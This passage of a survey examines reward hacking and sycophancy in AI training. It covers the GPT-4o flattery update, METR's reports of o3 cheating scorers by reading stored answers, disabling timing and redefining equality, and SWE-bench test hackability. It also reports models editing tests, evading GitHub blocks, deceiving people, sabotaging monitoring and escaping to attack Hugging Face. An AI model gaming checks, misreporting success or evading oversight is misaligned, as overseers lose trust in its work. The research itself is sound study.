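where κ measures this extra pull, and p gives more weight to the programs on which the model still wavers. The extra pull fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. Runs with a ratio only slightly above 1 may therefore become less honest at first and recover later. When the researchers trained one model only on buggy programs, the early drop disappeared. But after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

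The experiments tested the prediction in seven settings, using small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in constant bluffing. Just below 1, the result depended on whether the model could improve before it gave up honesty. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, one run received r only for valid evidence, and the other received it at random, with the same average reward at the start. Of the nine runs that checked the evidence, five stayed honest and two ended between honesty and constant bluffing. All nine runs with random rewards ended in bluffing. When the evidence was checked, training raised p, which could make honesty worthwhile before the model abandoned it.

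Increasing the reward for bug reports does not always help. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 per cent before this training. On the logic puzzles, it worked better to reward honest answers highly at first, then lower the reward once p had risen. Both possible answers to those puzzles can be proved, so a designer can also reward only valid proofs. Models trained that way stayed honest on at least 90 per cent of the relevant puzzles.

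The models that learned to bluff on the simpler logic puzzles could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and it still separated the two kinds well afterwards.

### Small models, planted flaws and frontier training

Researchers can identify the cause of a failure by planting a flaw and training a second model without it, but this doesn't show how often developers make such mistakes. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted bugs in simple verifiers and tried answers from a fixed collection. In 94 of 100 trials with a mathematics verifier, the search found a rewarded wrong answer within two attempts. Some exploits therefore need little search, but the collection already contained them, and a language model would have to come up with them itself.

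Null results from small models are also hard to extend to larger ones. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, and a stronger model may try exploits that a small one never would. Zhang's tasks were short, and longer programs could offer more ways to pass a test without completing the task. A stronger model may also gain less reward by cheating on easy tasks, since rewriting the test adds almost nothing if the model can already solve nearly every number puzzle.

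Frontier training also makes the true score harder to measure. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked two much stronger AI models to judge programs by reading them, without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a wrong one that had passed the weak tests 89 per cent of the time when the small model had written the wrong programs, but only 62 per cent when DeepSeek had written them. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 79 and 64 per cent. Neither model was clearly better at judging the other's programs than its own, so the stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder to spot, even in short Python tasks.

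## Evidence from deployed models and the tests used to train them

Developers and outside evaluators have also reported failures that nobody planted. These reports show that a failure happens in practice, and sometimes how it got past the checks. They can't show which way of teaching fails more often, because nobody picked the cases at random or compared the same model taught in two ways. The reports also depend on what people notice, and a flattering answer that looks helpful is harder to notice than an edited test, which leaves a record in the model's files.

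### A chatbot update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

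Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 higher. If OpenAI adds one or two of the new signals, the frank answer still scores higher overall, but if it adds all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, without enough attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

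Several checks missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and training had already rewarded answers that earn a thumbs-up.

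OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions of a model's behaviour, even when the numerical results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Feedback from users is more reliable in some settings. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports on about 125,000 working sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the team's company. An AI model labelled each of the engineers' replies. After the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and only 3.5 per cent positive. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, in one case by 13.3 percentage points. An engineer can usually run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan may not learn for years whether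 the praise was deserved.

### Written principles and how models learn them

OpenAI had already written a section against flattery into its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A document like this is a direct specification in ordinary language, but it affects a model only once someone turns it into training data or rewards. Developers can fine-tune the model on example answers written to follow the principles, or use a judge to score how well answers fit the document. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the considerations behind its reward signals, along with whether users like the answers.

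In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises its own draft answers against a principle from a written document, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The model rewrites the answers and then learns from the rewritten versions. Next, a model picks which of two answers follows the principles better, and its choices train a reward model, as human comparisons do in ordinary RLHF. The developer has written the task down, but the model being trained learns from demonstrations and feedback that another model produced by interpreting the document. Each step can introduce mistakes, even if the document is right.

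A written principle is still useful when training goes wrong. Users had liked the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI had no reason to withdraw it based on the thumbs data alone, but it could judge the update a failure by the standard in its Model Spec. Nobody had built a test for that part of the document, however, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals is not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them.

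A reward can also miss what a written description means, as OpenAI found with a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. Its instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm about science. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. When staff compared answers to the same task, the personality's reward tended to favour those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

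The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused answers that models had written during training as examples for later training. Answers shaped by the flawed reward thus became demonstrations. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the examples, and told GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins when working as a coding agent. Staff could trace this habit because a word is easy to count, but a slight tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way and be much harder to find.

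### Models that game their scoring

Models can exploit tests written for code in different ways. The evaluation organisation METR gives AI models software and research tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several ways OpenAI's o3 got high scores without doing the work. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, it searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that. It also switched off a function that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, it redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the right one.

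METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks and about 30 per cent of its runs on the RE-Bench tasks, including every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rates may differ because models could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder.

The true rates may be higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another AI model search the records for cheating, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of a different model, each found cases the other missed. Some cases were hard to classify. In one coding task, o3 often tried to read stored answers from the computer, although none were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have taught the model to look for them.

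The model often showed that it knew what the user wanted. Asked ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, o3 answered no each time. METR also added different sentences to another task and counted how often o3 began with a plan to cheat, using 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| What METR added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
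|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences could easily be chance, but none of the sentences came close to stopping the behaviour. A model can therefore fail to follow an instruction that states the task correctly if training has favoured different behaviour.

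These results are only indirect evidence about training. As METR points out, o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its cheating must reflect something it had learned earlier. METR thinks o3 learned that cheating earns reward when it was trained on similar tasks.

Anthropic examined the training side more directly in November 2025 by studying environments from its own production training. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to exploit its tests also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it could have missed the problem.

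Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model then practises following an instruction, even a dubious one, instead of disobeying. Nobody fully understands why this helps. Later work found that the bad behaviour can return in particular contexts, and Anthropic recommends the method only as one safeguard among several.

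OpenAI had a more serious case in 2026. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then fixed the weaknesses and continued the training. Soon afterwards, the models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

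### Coding tests that accept wrong programs

If the tests accept wrong answers, models can pass them without breaking into anything. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this is possible in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from open-source software. Each task comes with a bug report, the developers' fix and a set of tests.

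For 49 of the tasks, Rajan asked an AI model to write up to three patches each that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For every patch that passed, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the developers' fix. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the developers' fix on at least one input. One such patch returned the exact bytes the test expected, and another worked only for the file names that appeared in the test.

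| Attacker | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Tasks where results differed on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29, 28 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without part of the correct fix, three runs | 14, 18, 15 | 5, 7, 3 |

The number of hackable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the tests. In the first two rows, the attacker could read up to 30 lines of the correct fix, which a model in training could not. The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the developers' fix in some unrelated case may still be a valid solution.

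The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 14 hackable tasks for Sonnet 4. In three of them, the only patches that passed were correct fixes that the attacker had submitted as wrong ones. Rajan found this only by comparing the patches with the developers' own.

Rajan also looked at published results from 134 AI systems. On average, they solved 63.5 per cent of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run and 25.7 per cent of the others. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the gap was 28.6 percentage points. Most of this gap arises because the hackable tasks are largely the ones that an AI model can pass at all, rather than because weak tests inflate scores. Sonnet 5.5 had got at least one patch past the tests in 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and those 32 show almost the same gap, 27.1 points. After combining three attacks, Rajan found a small further difference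 that chance is unlikely to explain, but 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass were hackable, which leaves only four for comparison.

To find out what the tests had rewarded in practice, not just what an attack could get past them, Rajan examined recorded solutions that other developers had used to train a coding model. All of them had been selected because they passed their tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the correct fix, 19.4 per cent also gave a different result on an input from the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes, and most of the other differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. Similar checks put the share of wrong fixes at 5.4 per cent in a second training set and 2.3 per cent in a third. No person checked these judgements.

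In Zhang's experiments, weak tests did little harm to small models, probably because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task seldom helps with another. Some of the wrong patches that Rajan found may be more reusable. One checked for the random numbers that the test would generate and returned the expected answers from a table, a trick that could work for other tests with fixed random seeds.

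Models use these weaknesses less often than an attacker could. On a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, an attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from leading models. The true number may be larger, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only when a program that ran it found a difference and three AI reviews also rejected it. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on the same benchmark, but it used other models and a different rule.

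Repairing the tests is also error-prone. When an AI model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 62 per cent of those that ran properly also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one had been.

### Shortcuts that remain after hardening

Better tests would not remove every shortcut. The Qwen Team argues that a test covers only part of what someone wants, and that people often can't state the rest until they see a program that gets it wrong. A test of the finished program also doesn't show where the program came from, so a model that finds the published fix online earns the same reward as one that worked it out.

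The Qwen developers deleted later changes from each project's history, since these could include the fix, and disconnected tasks from the internet where possible. They then reviewed how one of their models behaved under these restrictions. It passed 60 per cent of its training attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
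| Changed the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitted the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looked for an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The hardening seems to have removed the advantage of tampering, although the model may also have tampered mainly when it was already stuck. The model still passed more often when it retrieved a solution. A designer can block known sources of solutions, but a model that can search may find others. Rogero reports that when the Qwen developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

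The developers therefore added a monitor that checks everything the model does during training and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the list. A pass is clean in the table if the monitor found nothing suspicious.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor in training | Clean passes, no monitor in training | All passes, monitor in training | Clean passes, monitor in training |
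|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though more than half of that model's successes on SWE-Bench Verified relied on shortcuts.

The weakness of this evidence is that the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes were clean. A model that had learned a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise would also score well. METR had warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat more subtly, and recommended using the monitor to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring. The Qwen developers' regular reviews are meant to reduce this risk, but a reviewer can add only the shortcuts it identifies.

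The Qwen developers had the same problem when training a model to build web pages. An AI judge that scored the code and a few screenshots favoured longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. They replaced it with a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable, and test scores were higher.

### Measured rates in 2026

Cheating has become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

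Cheating rates also vary widely with the test, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how prone a model is to cheating in general. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the solutions to coding tasks in a folder that models were not supposed to need. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 34.5 per cent of runs, or 15.9 per cent after a general warning to avoid unintended solutions. They also ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on two existing tests for cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated in at least 78 per cent of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated in at most 2 per cent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

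Developers publish some cheating rates of their own in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. On coding problems with no honest solution, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 per cent of the time, and 20.0 per cent when the prompt told it not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its system card. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0 per cent of the time without that instruction and 37.5 per cent with it.

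Figures from ordinary use are rarer. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real conversations with coding agents for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review or monitoring. Both were common, and the behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2 per cent of the conversations. These agents were working for users, so test scores can't have been the immediate reason for this behaviour.

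GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the lowest published cheating rate. It never cheated in a test that recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, according to the news site Transformer. This doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone, because even zero cases in 300 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, and the result applies only to tasks of that kind. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, did not find it encouraging that particular kinds of bad behaviour had fallen from high rates to almost nothing in one generation. METR had written in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
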